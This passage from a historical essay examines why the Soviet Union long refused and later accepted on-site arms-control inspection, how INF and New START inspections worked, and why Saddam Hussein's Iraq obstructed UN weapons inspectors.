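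The number of tremors was also in doubt. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts reported that earthquakes that looked like explosions were much more common than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet scientists rightly disputed this. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years. With fewer earthquakes to investigate, a smaller quota would have given the same protection. Soviet negotiators saw the new data as an excuse to reopen a settled question.

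Soviet leaders also had some grounds for suspecting the motives behind inspection. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how important it was to the "Free World" to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford conclude that the wish to open up Soviet society strongly influenced American thinking about inspection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing, and conservative senators insisted on a system that nobody could evade. An American demand for many inspections therefore suited people who did not want a test ban at all.

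In December 1962, Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. He seems to have thought that this would settle the matter. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records what a Soviet official told the American magazine editor Norman Cousins. The official said that Kennedy's science adviser had mentioned two or three inspections as enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy asked for more. He warned that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy of seeking agreements with the West. Khrushchev also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy later called it an "honest misunderstanding".

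Kennedy tried to address the fear of espionage directly. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he offered to accept any reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled to a site, provided that they could confirm they were in the right place and search a limited area. He also promised to work out an arrangement for any suspicious tremor next to a secret defence installation. However, according to Kokeyev and Androsov, the Western powers wanted each team to be able to search 500 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 25 kilometres across.

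By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of three visits. When the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him that inspectors would not spy, he compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, according to Harriman in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

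In the same meeting he offered to accept Western inspectors at railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads, in return for Soviet inspectors in the West. Harriman asked about missile bases, which the offer did not cover.

Three weeks later the two governments and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed the underground tests that had caused the dispute, as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The treaty reduced fallout, but it also made underground testing routine, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop their arsenals.

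### What satellites could count

In the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, known as SALT, the two governments avoided the dispute over inspection by limiting launchers. SALT I, signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers. Shearer notes that the agreement became possible only after the United States dropped its demand for on-site inspection. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or hide things from them, and set up a Standing Consultative Commission where officials could raise suspicions in private.

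These promises involved more openness than they may appear to. A state that agrees not to hide its silos from satellites gives up some secrecy, even though no foreigner enters the country. SALT II, signed in 1979, went further. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators agreed to count each missile as carrying the largest number tested on its type. They counted every Soviet SS-18 as carrying ten, for example, although it could have carried many more. The parties also had to add visible differences between weapons that looked alike but had different tasks, such as bombers with and without long-range cruise missiles.

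Some limits were not possible with these methods, and neither treaty restricted the production of missiles or the number in storage. Shearer argues that counting launchers encouraged both countries to put more warheads on each missile, since SALT I did not limit warheads. Missiles with many warheads were attractive targets because one incoming warhead could destroy several, which gave each side more reason to strike first. Avoiding inspection therefore had a drawback for both countries. Still, Soviet figures that Kokeyev and Androsov reproduce show that the Soviet Union dismantled 616 launchers and bombers under the two treaties, and the United States 290.

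At least one US official did not regret the absence of inspectors. When sending Shearer's study to the director of the CIA in 1985, the official asked why the United States would want limits so detailed that they needed on-site inspection, when the other party was "neurotic about secrecy".

Soviet negotiators allowed one exception. In a 1976 treaty with the United States on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, they agreed to give American observers access to the explosion sites. Neither country had ratified the treaty by 1985, but it showed that the Soviet government could accept foreign observers at a place it had chosen and prepared.

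### Four motives

A wish to hide violations fits the refusal of 1946 better than the later ones. The Baruch Plan would have banned the Soviet bomb programme, which Stalin meant to continue. There is much less evidence that Khrushchev refused test-ban inspections because he planned to test in secret, and he resumed testing openly in 1961, during an informal moratorium. SALT contained few limits that the Soviet Union could have broken without being detected by satellite. The clearest case of hidden cheating in these years was the Soviet Union's continued development of biological weapons after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections.

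**Denying targets.** Khrushchev's remarks to Thompson and his exclusion of missile bases in 1963 suggest that he feared for the survival of a small missile force. The same fear explains the rejection of Open Skies, when the Soviet nuclear force consisted mostly of bombers on airfields. It explains less about the refusal of inspections under a test ban. A team investigating a tremor in a remote area would learn little about missile bases unless one happened to be nearby, and Khrushchev believed that the Americans already knew where the bases were. By the time of SALT, satellites had located the silos.

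The wish to **hide weakness** best explains Soviet resistance to inspection from 1955 to 1963. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and Thompson had reached the same conclusion at the time. Khrushchev had little reason to invent this admission, though he may have simplified his motives in retrospect. The British had a similar fear in the 1930s, but Khrushchev was hiding his weakness from an enemy, as the trade-off model assumes. Yet he offered three inspections in 1960 and again in 1962, when his missile force was small, so weakness alone cannot explain why he withdrew the offer in 1963. By then he had made a concession at home and abroad and received nothing for it.

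Khrushchev's behaviour does not fit well with the common Western assumption that the Soviet police state refused inspection because it could not tolerate foreigners travelling about and talking to people. He offered to let inspectors live near railway junctions and ports but refused to let a team visit a remote valley three times a year, although the resident inspectors would have met many more Soviet citizens. He may have expected the West to decline, but he still offered to open ordinary places while keeping the missile bases closed, as one would expect from a government whose main concern was military. The assumption is more plausible for the Baruch Plan, which would have brought in far more foreigners than the later proposals and given them authority over part of Soviet industry. Kokeyev and Androsov also mention a fear that inspection would turn into "a kind of foreign patronage".

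None of the four motives explains the SALT years well. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles by about 1970, so it had less weakness to hide, and satellites could photograph most of the targets on its territory. Kokeyev and Androsov call the continued refusal "an anachronism". They say that distrust of Western demands had hardened into a bias against on-site inspection, which outlasted the military reasons for it. Blaming habit and earlier leaders suited Gorbachev's government. The account also leaves out the Soviet armed forces, whose officers had their own reasons to keep foreigners and civilians away from their bases. Until the 1980s, Soviet leaders seldom had to decide whether a missile agreement was worth opening a base, because the United States had stopped making on-site inspection a condition of limiting missiles.

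## Why the Soviet Union accepted inspection in the INF Treaty

In December 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty allowed American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory for up to thirteen years. Khrushchev's last offer to admit inspectors, in 1963, had excluded missile bases. Gorbachev opened them to inspection while the Soviet Union was still a one-party state with a large secret police.

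The missiles had caused a long crisis in Europe. From 1977 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there and offered to negotiate. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. Soviet negotiators refused, then walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became party leader.

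### From a vague offer to inspection "everywhere"

Gorbachev's first offer of inspection concerned nuclear tests. He had halted Soviet testing in the summer of 1985, and on 5 December he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve questions about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. Time called the offer deliberately vague and suggested that he wanted to block tests of weapons for Reagan's planned missile defence. Inspecting a test ban would also have revealed little, since seismometers outside the country could already detect most underground explosions. In January 1986 Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in principle for nuclear disarmament generally.

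Private scientists were the first to arrive with instruments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing, so they had no Soviet explosions to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities made them switch off their instruments during tests.

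The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 was the first to oblige the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors to military activities on its own territory. It required its 35 member states to announce large exercises, which might disguise preparations for an attack, 42 days ahead and to invite observers if more than 17,000 troops took part. A suspicious state could also send four officers to inspect, and the host could not refuse. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce that his government would accept inspection. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, records just five challenge inspections in 1987, only one of them American.

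At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan agreed on general principles for checking compliance with a missile treaty. The two sides would exchange data, watch each other destroy missiles and inspect whatever remained. But Gorbachev made any agreement conditional on limits to American missile defence, and in the following months his negotiators avoided discussing how inspection would work. This account comes from *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared for the Senate.

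Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987. Records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), an American research organisation that publishes declassified documents, show how his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for the change. Yakovlev said that the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He added that the initiative would distract Europeans from the resumption of Soviet nuclear testing. He said little about military security except that concessions need not harm it.

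On 12 March the United States presented its inspection plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that American officials had in mind about 200 people on each side, posted at between six and 14 facilities. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspect site at short notice, and the host would not be allowed to refuse. An official conceded that the Soviet Union could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but said the United States would then ask to see the KGB's. He expected the Soviets to show restraint because they had more to lose from such an exchange. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole plan.

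In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more verification than the United States was ready for, according to the National Security Archive. Two weeks later the negotiator Alexei Obukhov presented a Soviet draft treaty to reporters in Geneva and called for "verification and inspection everywhere" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*), including depots, factories and bases in third countries.

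The draft itself was less sweeping. It gave inspectors access to private American factories and to American bases around the world, but Staples notes that it included no right to inspect suspect sites and no inspections to check the initial data. In June Soviet negotiators still could not explain important parts of it. Staples, whose paper went to senators about to vote on the treaty, credits American persistence with nearly everything, but the gaps in the draft were real. Gorbachev had probably decided on inspection before his officials had worked out what it would involve.

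The United States then retreated from its demand for inspection "anywhere, anytime". Until July 1987, both sides had expected to keep 100 warheads each on such missiles. When Gorbachev agreed to give up all of them, checking became easier, because any missile seen after the deadline would be a violation. American officials also had to consider that Soviet inspectors would gain the same rights in the United States. They weighed Soviet access to secret facilities and private property against the chance of catching a hidden missile, and chose more limited inspection. As late as 10 September, according to Vaynman, Reagan's advisers put the level of verification at the top of their list of unresolved issues when they met the president in a Miami hotel room. Four days later, American negotiators presented a simpler set of rules.

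The Americans had by then also decided that they no longer needed to monitor missile factories permanently. But in October, Soviet officials told them that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked almost the same as that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted and the Soviet Union was still building. The officials proposed that Americans monitor the SS-25 assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The Soviet government had good reason to volunteer for one of the treaty's most intrusive measures, since the Americans might otherwise have demanded limits on the SS-25.

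### How the inspections worked

Each side began by telling the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were, and supplied dimensions, photographs and plans of every site. When the United States made its proposal in March, it had never seen an SS-20. The Soviet Union handed over its figures in four instalments, the last of them six days before the signing.

Inspectors then checked the figures in *baseline inspections*, which gave both sides a confirmed starting point. In the sixty days from 1 July 1988, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. According to Harahan, the two sides had the right to carry out more than 340 inspections of all kinds in the first year. Early American plans called for up to 400 staff and a budget of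 more than $120 million a year.

The Soviet Union and the United States burned, crushed or blew up their missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The Soviet Union could also destroy up to 100 by launching them during the first six months. Before a missile went to the destruction site, its owner removed the nuclear device and the guidance system. Inspectors therefore never examined a warhead, and the owner could keep the nuclear material. This protected the most sensitive parts of the weapon, but the treaty therefore reduced the number of missiles without reducing the number of warheads.

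Further inspections confirmed that former missile bases had closed. For thirteen years each side could also send teams at short notice to listed sites, including those it had already seen emptied. A team named its target only after arriving in the country, and the host had to take it there within hours. Soviet negotiators had first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles their hosts showed them, but eventually agreed that inspectors could look inside any building or container at the site large enough to hold a missile or one of its stages. The size rule provided much of the protection for other secrets, because inspectors could not open filing cabinets or small equipment.

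*Portal monitoring* is a permanent watch on what leaves a facility, without free access to its interior. Up to 30 Americans at Votkinsk patrolled the perimeter and checked the exits day and night. They could scan every missile canister that came out and open eight a year to measure the stages inside, but they did not enter the assembly halls. A Soviet team did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The two sides argued for months over the large X-ray machine at Votkinsk, and in March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out unscanned before the two sides agreed on a procedure. The dispute shows that a government can accept inspection in principle and still worry about what a particular instrument will reveal.

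A similar problem arose at the bases, because the Soviet army moved SS-25s into some that the SS-20s had left. Opening a canister would have shown the Americans a modern missile that the treaty did not limit, so inspectors instead held a neutron detector at agreed points outside it. The three warheads of an SS-20 gave off neutrons in a different pattern from the single warhead of an SS-25, and the two sides had taken reference measurements on both types. The neutron count was enough to tell the missiles apart but disclosed little about the warheads' design, whereas detailed gamma-ray measurements would have disclosed much more. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases up to six times a year, at American request, and bring the missiles out for satellites to photograph.

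By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union also opened more than four times as many sites to inspection as the United States did.

### A smaller danger and a larger prize

Coe and Vaynman, whose model explains why an honest state might refuse inspection, attribute the Soviet reversal partly to a lower estimate of the military risk. The treaty's design offers some support for this, independent of what Soviet leaders said. Inspecting a missile base can reveal how to target it, but these bases were about to lose their missiles. The inspectors saw no warheads and no factory interiors. By 1987 the Soviet Union also had thousands of other nuclear weapons that the inspectors would never visit, whereas in 1962 Khrushchev had feared for a force so small that the Americans could inspect nearly all of it.

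The Soviet Union also had more to gain from the INF Treaty than from a test ban. Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes, and the Soviet Union had no defence against them. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) quotes Gorbachev's memoirs as saying that the treaty "literally removed a pistol held to our head". A government might accept inspection to remove such a threat even if it had refused the same inspection for a test ban. But the Pershings had arrived in 1983, and Gorbachev's two predecessors did not offer to admit inspectors to get rid of them.

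If danger and reward explain the Soviet reversal on inspection, a state does not need to liberalise before accepting it. An authoritarian state that keeps censorship and one-party rule would still accept inspection if its rival offered to give up something the state greatly feared, and if inspectors would mainly see forces that were about to be eliminated. It would refuse if they had to inspect forces it intended to keep.

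Coe and Vaynman also argue that Soviet leaders had come to believe that military secrecy was hiding incompetence. Two events supported this belief. In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded after years in which faults in Soviet reactors had been kept secret. In May 1987 a West German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin, and Gorbachev dismissed his defence minister. Gorbachev had made his main offers of inspection before the flight, so it could at most have weakened later resistance to inspection.

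The armed forces do not seem to have resisted very hard. The National Security Archive finds that they supported the treaty because it removed the Pershings, though many officers objected to including the shorter-range missiles. They particularly resented the loss of 239 new SS-23s, which by Soviet reckoning could fly only 400 kilometres and so should not have been banned. These officers may have objected more to losing the missiles than to letting Americans inspect them.

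If this explanation is right, a ruler's willingness to accept inspection depends on his relationship with his generals. A dictator who suspects his army of lying to him could use foreign inspectors to check its claims, whether or not he is liberalising, but one who relies on the army to stay in power has reason not to embarrass it with inspections.

### Doubt about the other side

According to the theory in *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's book on political upheaval, Gorbachev's rise to power made the Americans less sure that Moscow would cheat, so an agreement with inspection became worth the risk.

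With inspection, the Americans could gain from an agreement without trusting Gorbachev, as long as they were no longer nearly certain that he would cheat. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an agreement is worth 10 to the United States if the Soviet Union keeps it. If the Soviet Union cheats, the United States loses 20 without inspectors but only 4 with them, because they would discover the cheating early. Inspection itself reduces the value of the agreement by 2 in either case. If the Americans put the chance of cheating at 90 per cent, they can expect to lose 17 from an agreement without inspection and 4.6 from one with it, so they sign neither. At 50 per cent, they can expect to lose 5 without inspection but gain 1 with it.

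The same reasoning explains why states on better terms usually manage with informal understandings. At a 10 per cent chance of cheating, the invented agreement is worth 7 without inspectors but only 6.6 with them. When upheaval makes such states doubt each other, Vaynman expects them to hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

Vaynman tests the theory on the book's catalogue of agreements, comparing pairs of states that signed one with pairs that did not. The measures of upheaval include changes of leader, cabinet changes, demonstrations, riots and strikes. One set of regressions estimates how upheaval affects the chance that two states sign an agreement. Another estimates how much information the agreement requires, with self-reporting requiring the least and observation and inspection the most. The book grew out of Vaynman's 2014 dissertation,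 which covered agreements from 1816 to 2007. The dissertation found that leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. Vaynman also reported that the kind of monitoring depended, as expected, on the two states' past relations.

Agreements are still rare. The catalogue averages fewer than one a year worldwide, so upheaval could multiply the chance of an agreement between two particular rivals and still leave it small. It is also hard to separate the effects of doubt and real change in the statistics, because a new leader may make the other side less certain about his country's policy, but he may also simply have a better policy.

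American uncertainty about Gorbachev helps explain why Reagan's government took the risk of signing the INF Treaty. It explains much less about why Gorbachev let inspectors in, since the United States had been asking for on-site inspection for decades and it was the Soviet answer that changed. Vaynman argues that Moscow was uncertain too, citing a December 1986 memorandum in which a Soviet official described Reagan's domestic position as serious. Yakovlev drew a similar conclusion two months later, though he was thinking more about how little time remained than about whether Reagan might keep his word. The Soviet successions of 1982 and 1984 are also a difficulty for this argument, because each brought a new leader to power without producing an agreement. Vaynman answers that Gorbachev changed personnel and policy far more than his predecessors had.

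On this theory, an authoritarian state can become a partner without liberalising, but mostly at moments of upheaval. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, one of Vaynman's case studies, fits this pattern. Iran elected a new president in 2013 and accepted intensive monitoring two years later, while its supreme leader and security services stayed in place. A regime whose leadership and policies look settled would give its rivals no such opportunity for agreement, even if its proposals were reasonable.

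### Openness and money

Gorbachev presented inspection as part of a wider change. He called for openness at home, *glasnost*, and for "new thinking" abroad, based on the idea that the Soviet Union could not be secure while its rivals felt threatened. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust. If openness was the decisive cause, the INF Treaty gives little reason to expect agreements with governments that are tightening their control.

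Inspection did not require a free press or competitive elections, since the Soviet Union accepted it before it had either. Gorbachev offered to admit inspectors in December 1985, before glasnost had got far, and accepted them at Stockholm the following year. American officers were already measuring Soviet missiles when the Soviet government first published a realistic defence budget in 1989, and the Communist Party kept its legal monopoly of power until 1990. Inspection may well have required a leader willing to break with the habits of his own security services, and Gorbachev's domestic programme is good evidence that he was.

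Economic pressure is the most familiar explanation. The arms race was a heavy burden on a stagnating economy, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on it. But giving up missiles that were already built and deployed offered only modest savings, and destroying them cost money. The larger savings would come from the agreements he hoped to sign next, on halving long-range nuclear weapons and cutting conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. Economic pressure therefore helps explain why he wanted arms control in general, but it explains less about his change of mind on inspection, since Khrushchev had also wanted to cut military spending and had refused inspection. If this explanation is right, an authoritarian state that is not liberalising will accept inspection when an arms race becomes too expensive and refuse it while the state can still afford to compete.

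All these conditions changed within a few years in one country, under one leader, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. Still, the Soviet Union came to accept inspection of sites it had guarded for decades, without a change of regime. Gorbachev's leadership would probably be the hardest part to repeat elsewhere.

### The laboratories that stayed closed

While American inspectors were starting work at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, despite having promised in 1972 to have none. Much of the work took place in institutes of Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Its scientists worked on weaponising plague, anthrax and smallpox throughout the INF negotiations and the baseline inspections.

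The West learned how big the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of these institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British diplomats confronted Gorbachev's government the next spring. The government let a joint team visit several sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials cleaned up the sites beforehand, restricted access and denied that any of the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had been offensive.

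Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Gorbachev had signed the programme's five-year plan in 1986. That claim rests largely on Alibek's word, but in May 1990 the Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent Gorbachev a memorandum describing the programme, and it continued after that. At the least, Gorbachev did not force the laboratories to be as open as the missile bases.

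The INF inspectors could not have found the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, because they could look only at sites on an agreed list, and only in spaces large enough to hold a missile. Opening the missile bases showed the Americans weapons that both sides had a right to own until the treaty took effect, whereas opening the laboratories would have meant Gorbachev confessing to nearly two decades of violations. Accepting inspectors in one field is therefore poor evidence that a government is honest in another, and the reputation for openness it gains can even help it hide violations elsewhere.

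### How long acceptance lasted

The right to make INF inspections expired in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied on its own satellites and intelligence. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to violate it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow, but the United States stayed away, arguing that a display chosen by Russia could not establish the missile's range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Gassert and colleagues note that both countries had also come to resent a ban that did not apply to China's missiles.

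Nobody can say whether inspectors would have prevented the treaty's collapse. Under the old rules, they could visit only listed sites connected with the missiles of 1987, so even if inspections had continued for longer, they might have missed a new missile built and tested somewhere else.

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a more direct test of whether an authoritarian government will keep accepting inspections. It allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Vladimir Putin's Russia became steadily more repressive after the treaty took effect in 2011, yet Russia and the United States carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is some evidence against the view that inspection depends on liberalisation, and it suggests that an authoritarian government can tolerate an established inspection routine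 that gives it equal access to its rival's bases.

In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let New START inspections resume, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its own inspectors from reaching American sites. The following February, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and asked how Americans could expect to inspect those bases at the same time. He had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, but this fear was not absurd, because an inspector's knowledge of a base becomes more dangerous when the inspector's government is helping someone attack it.

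*The Loop's Saving arms control in a changing world order* reports that talks on a successor to New START broke down in 2023, two years after the United States and Russia had extended the treaty to February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing its "central quantitative limits" for another year, according to the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, but he did not offer to readmit inspectors. Asked about the treaty in January 2026, President Trump said, "If it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February. At the end of March, Washington had still not replied to Putin's offer, according to Zubenko's interview with the American arms control advocate Daryl Kimball in *A New Strategic Reality* (2026).

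## Whether fear of inspection is peculiar to authoritarian rule

Putin asked how Americans could expect to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine was attacking. He was talking about his country's defences, and any government at war might have asked the same question. A dictator can also fear that inspectors will learn where he sleeps, who guards him and which of his officers are discontented. An enemy could use that knowledge to remove him without defeating his army.

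This fear for regime security is the one most likely to be peculiar to authoritarian rule. Voters can remove an elected leader without knowing how he is guarded. A foreign power could have him killed, but his deputy would take over under the same constitution, so the foreign power would gain much less than it would by killing an autocrat. The ruler's safety was central in Iraq, but the Soviet leaders' recorded objections to inspection hardly mention their own.

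### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would work with the IAEA to check that Iraq complied, and Iraq could not freely export oil until it had disarmed. The Soviet Union could bargain over every inspection in the INF Treaty, but the Security Council imposed these inspections on Iraq, which could refuse them only by obstructing them.

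For the first four years of inspections, Iraq obstructed the inspectors because it was hiding banned work. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had at first declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes and had tried to conceal its nuclear and biological ones. The weapons were essentially gone by the end of 1991, but security officers kept truckloads of technical documents and moved them between safe houses.

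In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials feared that he would reveal what they had hidden, so they drove the weapons documents to his chicken farm and led the inspectors there, to make it look as if he had hidden them himself. The inspectors noticed pebbles among the dust on the boxes, which suggested that someone had just thrown dirt over them.

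UNSCOM concluded that the government's leaders had organised the deception. It began to search for documents rather than weapons, and to inspect places that belonged to senior members of the regime. These searches led it to the Special Security Office, which had helped to hide the documents. The office also guarded Saddam, protected his palaces and watched the elite army units for disloyalty.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that this double role made an acceptable inspection almost impossible. Inspectors could not establish that the concealment had ended without entering the office's buildings and questioning its staff, which would also show them how Saddam protected himself. The palaces posed a similar problem because they were big enough to hide weapons work. According to the National Security Archive, one of them was a lakeside resort with stadiums, an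 amusement park and more than 600 houses for officials. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) recounts that Saddam later told American interrogators he never used the telephone and constantly moved between dwellings to evade his enemies. He therefore had reason to keep inspectors from studying his houses.

Saddam Hussein had real enemies. In June 1996, Iraqi security services broke up a CIA-backed coup plot among army officers. That same month, UNSCOM was demanding entry to sites of the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

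The American government admitted some of the spying. Springer (1999), in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, reports that the Clinton administration confirmed installing equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages, which could help show how Iraq was hiding weapons. Springer also cites a Washington Post report of a separate operation, unknown to UNSCOM, in which American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and hid antennas in it to pick up conversations between Iraqi commanders and their units. The White House would not comment on that report. In January 1999, officials had told Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, that any intelligence the United States received was a by-product of the search for weapons, and that they had not used the inspectors to help overthrow Saddam.

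Even if that was true, it would not have reassured Saddam. The agency whose messages the Americans intercepted hid weapons documents but also protected him, so recordings made to find weapons could also be used to target him. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Green Left's *Spies in UNSCOM* quotes the military analyst William Arkin, who wrote in the Washington Post that American officials had gained an "unprecedented intelligence bonanza from UNSCOM" and had persuaded themselves to bomb Saddam's internal security apparatus. Green Left was campaigning against a new war when it reprinted this, but Arkin's account matches what Iraqi officials had feared.

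According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until they left in 1998. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to palaces, the Special Security Office and similar places. This pattern cannot show whether Iraq was protecting Saddam or hiding weapons, because the people who guarded him also handled concealment.

Two senior officers of the Special Security Office told the Iraq Survey Group that, before inspections, Saddam's son Qusay had ordered staff to hide contingency war plans, lists of personnel, financial records, Saddam's orders and anything about Saddam's family. Officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors had gone. Most of these papers would have been far more useful to someone planning a coup than to someone looking for nerve gas. The two officers may have wanted to play down their part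 in hiding weapons, but searchers with free access to the country after the invasion found no significant stocks.

### Was he bluffing Iran?

The Iraq Survey Group itself preferred a different explanation. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved him. After losing them, he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. The group concluded that he was caught between proving he had disarmed, which might end the sanctions, and keeping up the doubt that deterred Iran.

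The best-known evidence comes from Saddam's conversations after his capture with the FBI agent George Piro. According to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*, Piro's notes for 11 June 2004 call the Iranian threat "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return. That refusal refers to the four years after December 1998, when there were no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, so this evidence does not explain the earlier confrontations at the palace gates.

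Another reason Saddam gave Piro was that the inspectors would have "directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage" (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*). Khrushchev had the same fear of exposing weakness and targets to a stronger enemy. A government can have that fear without pretending to own weapons it lacks.

The bluff is harder to document than the fear of a coup. One of Saddam's ministers told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing, and Iraqi diplomats were telling the world that the weapons were gone. Obstructing inspectors at missile factories and chemical plants would also have served a bluff aimed at Iran, yet Iraq concentrated its obstruction on places connected with Saddam's protection. The evidence that he feared a coup includes captured recordings of private discussions in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman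 report that in these recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings deserve more weight than what Saddam told his captors years later, when he had good reason to present himself as the man who had held back Iran.

Regime security probably explains most of the obstruction between 1996 and 1998, while fear of Iran helps explain why Saddam kept the inspectors out afterwards. But the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, and he told his scientists to keep their plans in their heads. Permanent monitoring would have prevented the rebuilding, so Coe and Vaynman go too far when they write that without the danger to his regime Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections.

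Saddam also had less and less to gain by cooperating. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. On 31 October 1998 President Clinton signed a law making it American policy to support Saddam's removal, and on the same day Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM. Iraq had been threatening to do so for months, so the law was probably not the cause. But a government has little reason to cooperate with a rival that it expects to seek its overthrow whatever it does.

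In late 2002, as an American army gathered in Kuwait, Saddam let inspectors back in and gave them access to the presidential sites. He was as much a dictator and as afraid of a coup as before, but an invasion had become the greater danger. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Coe and Vaynman note that some American intelligence analysts had suggested Iraq obstructed inspections partly out of fear for the regime's security, while senior officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons.

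### When democracies refuse

If the fear of inspection came only from dictatorship, democracies would accept intrusive inspection fairly readily. Dewey (1987) gave a reason to expect this in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Like Shearer, Dewey thought Moscow could learn a great deal from the American press and Congress, and also argued that an open political system would force Washington to keep its word.

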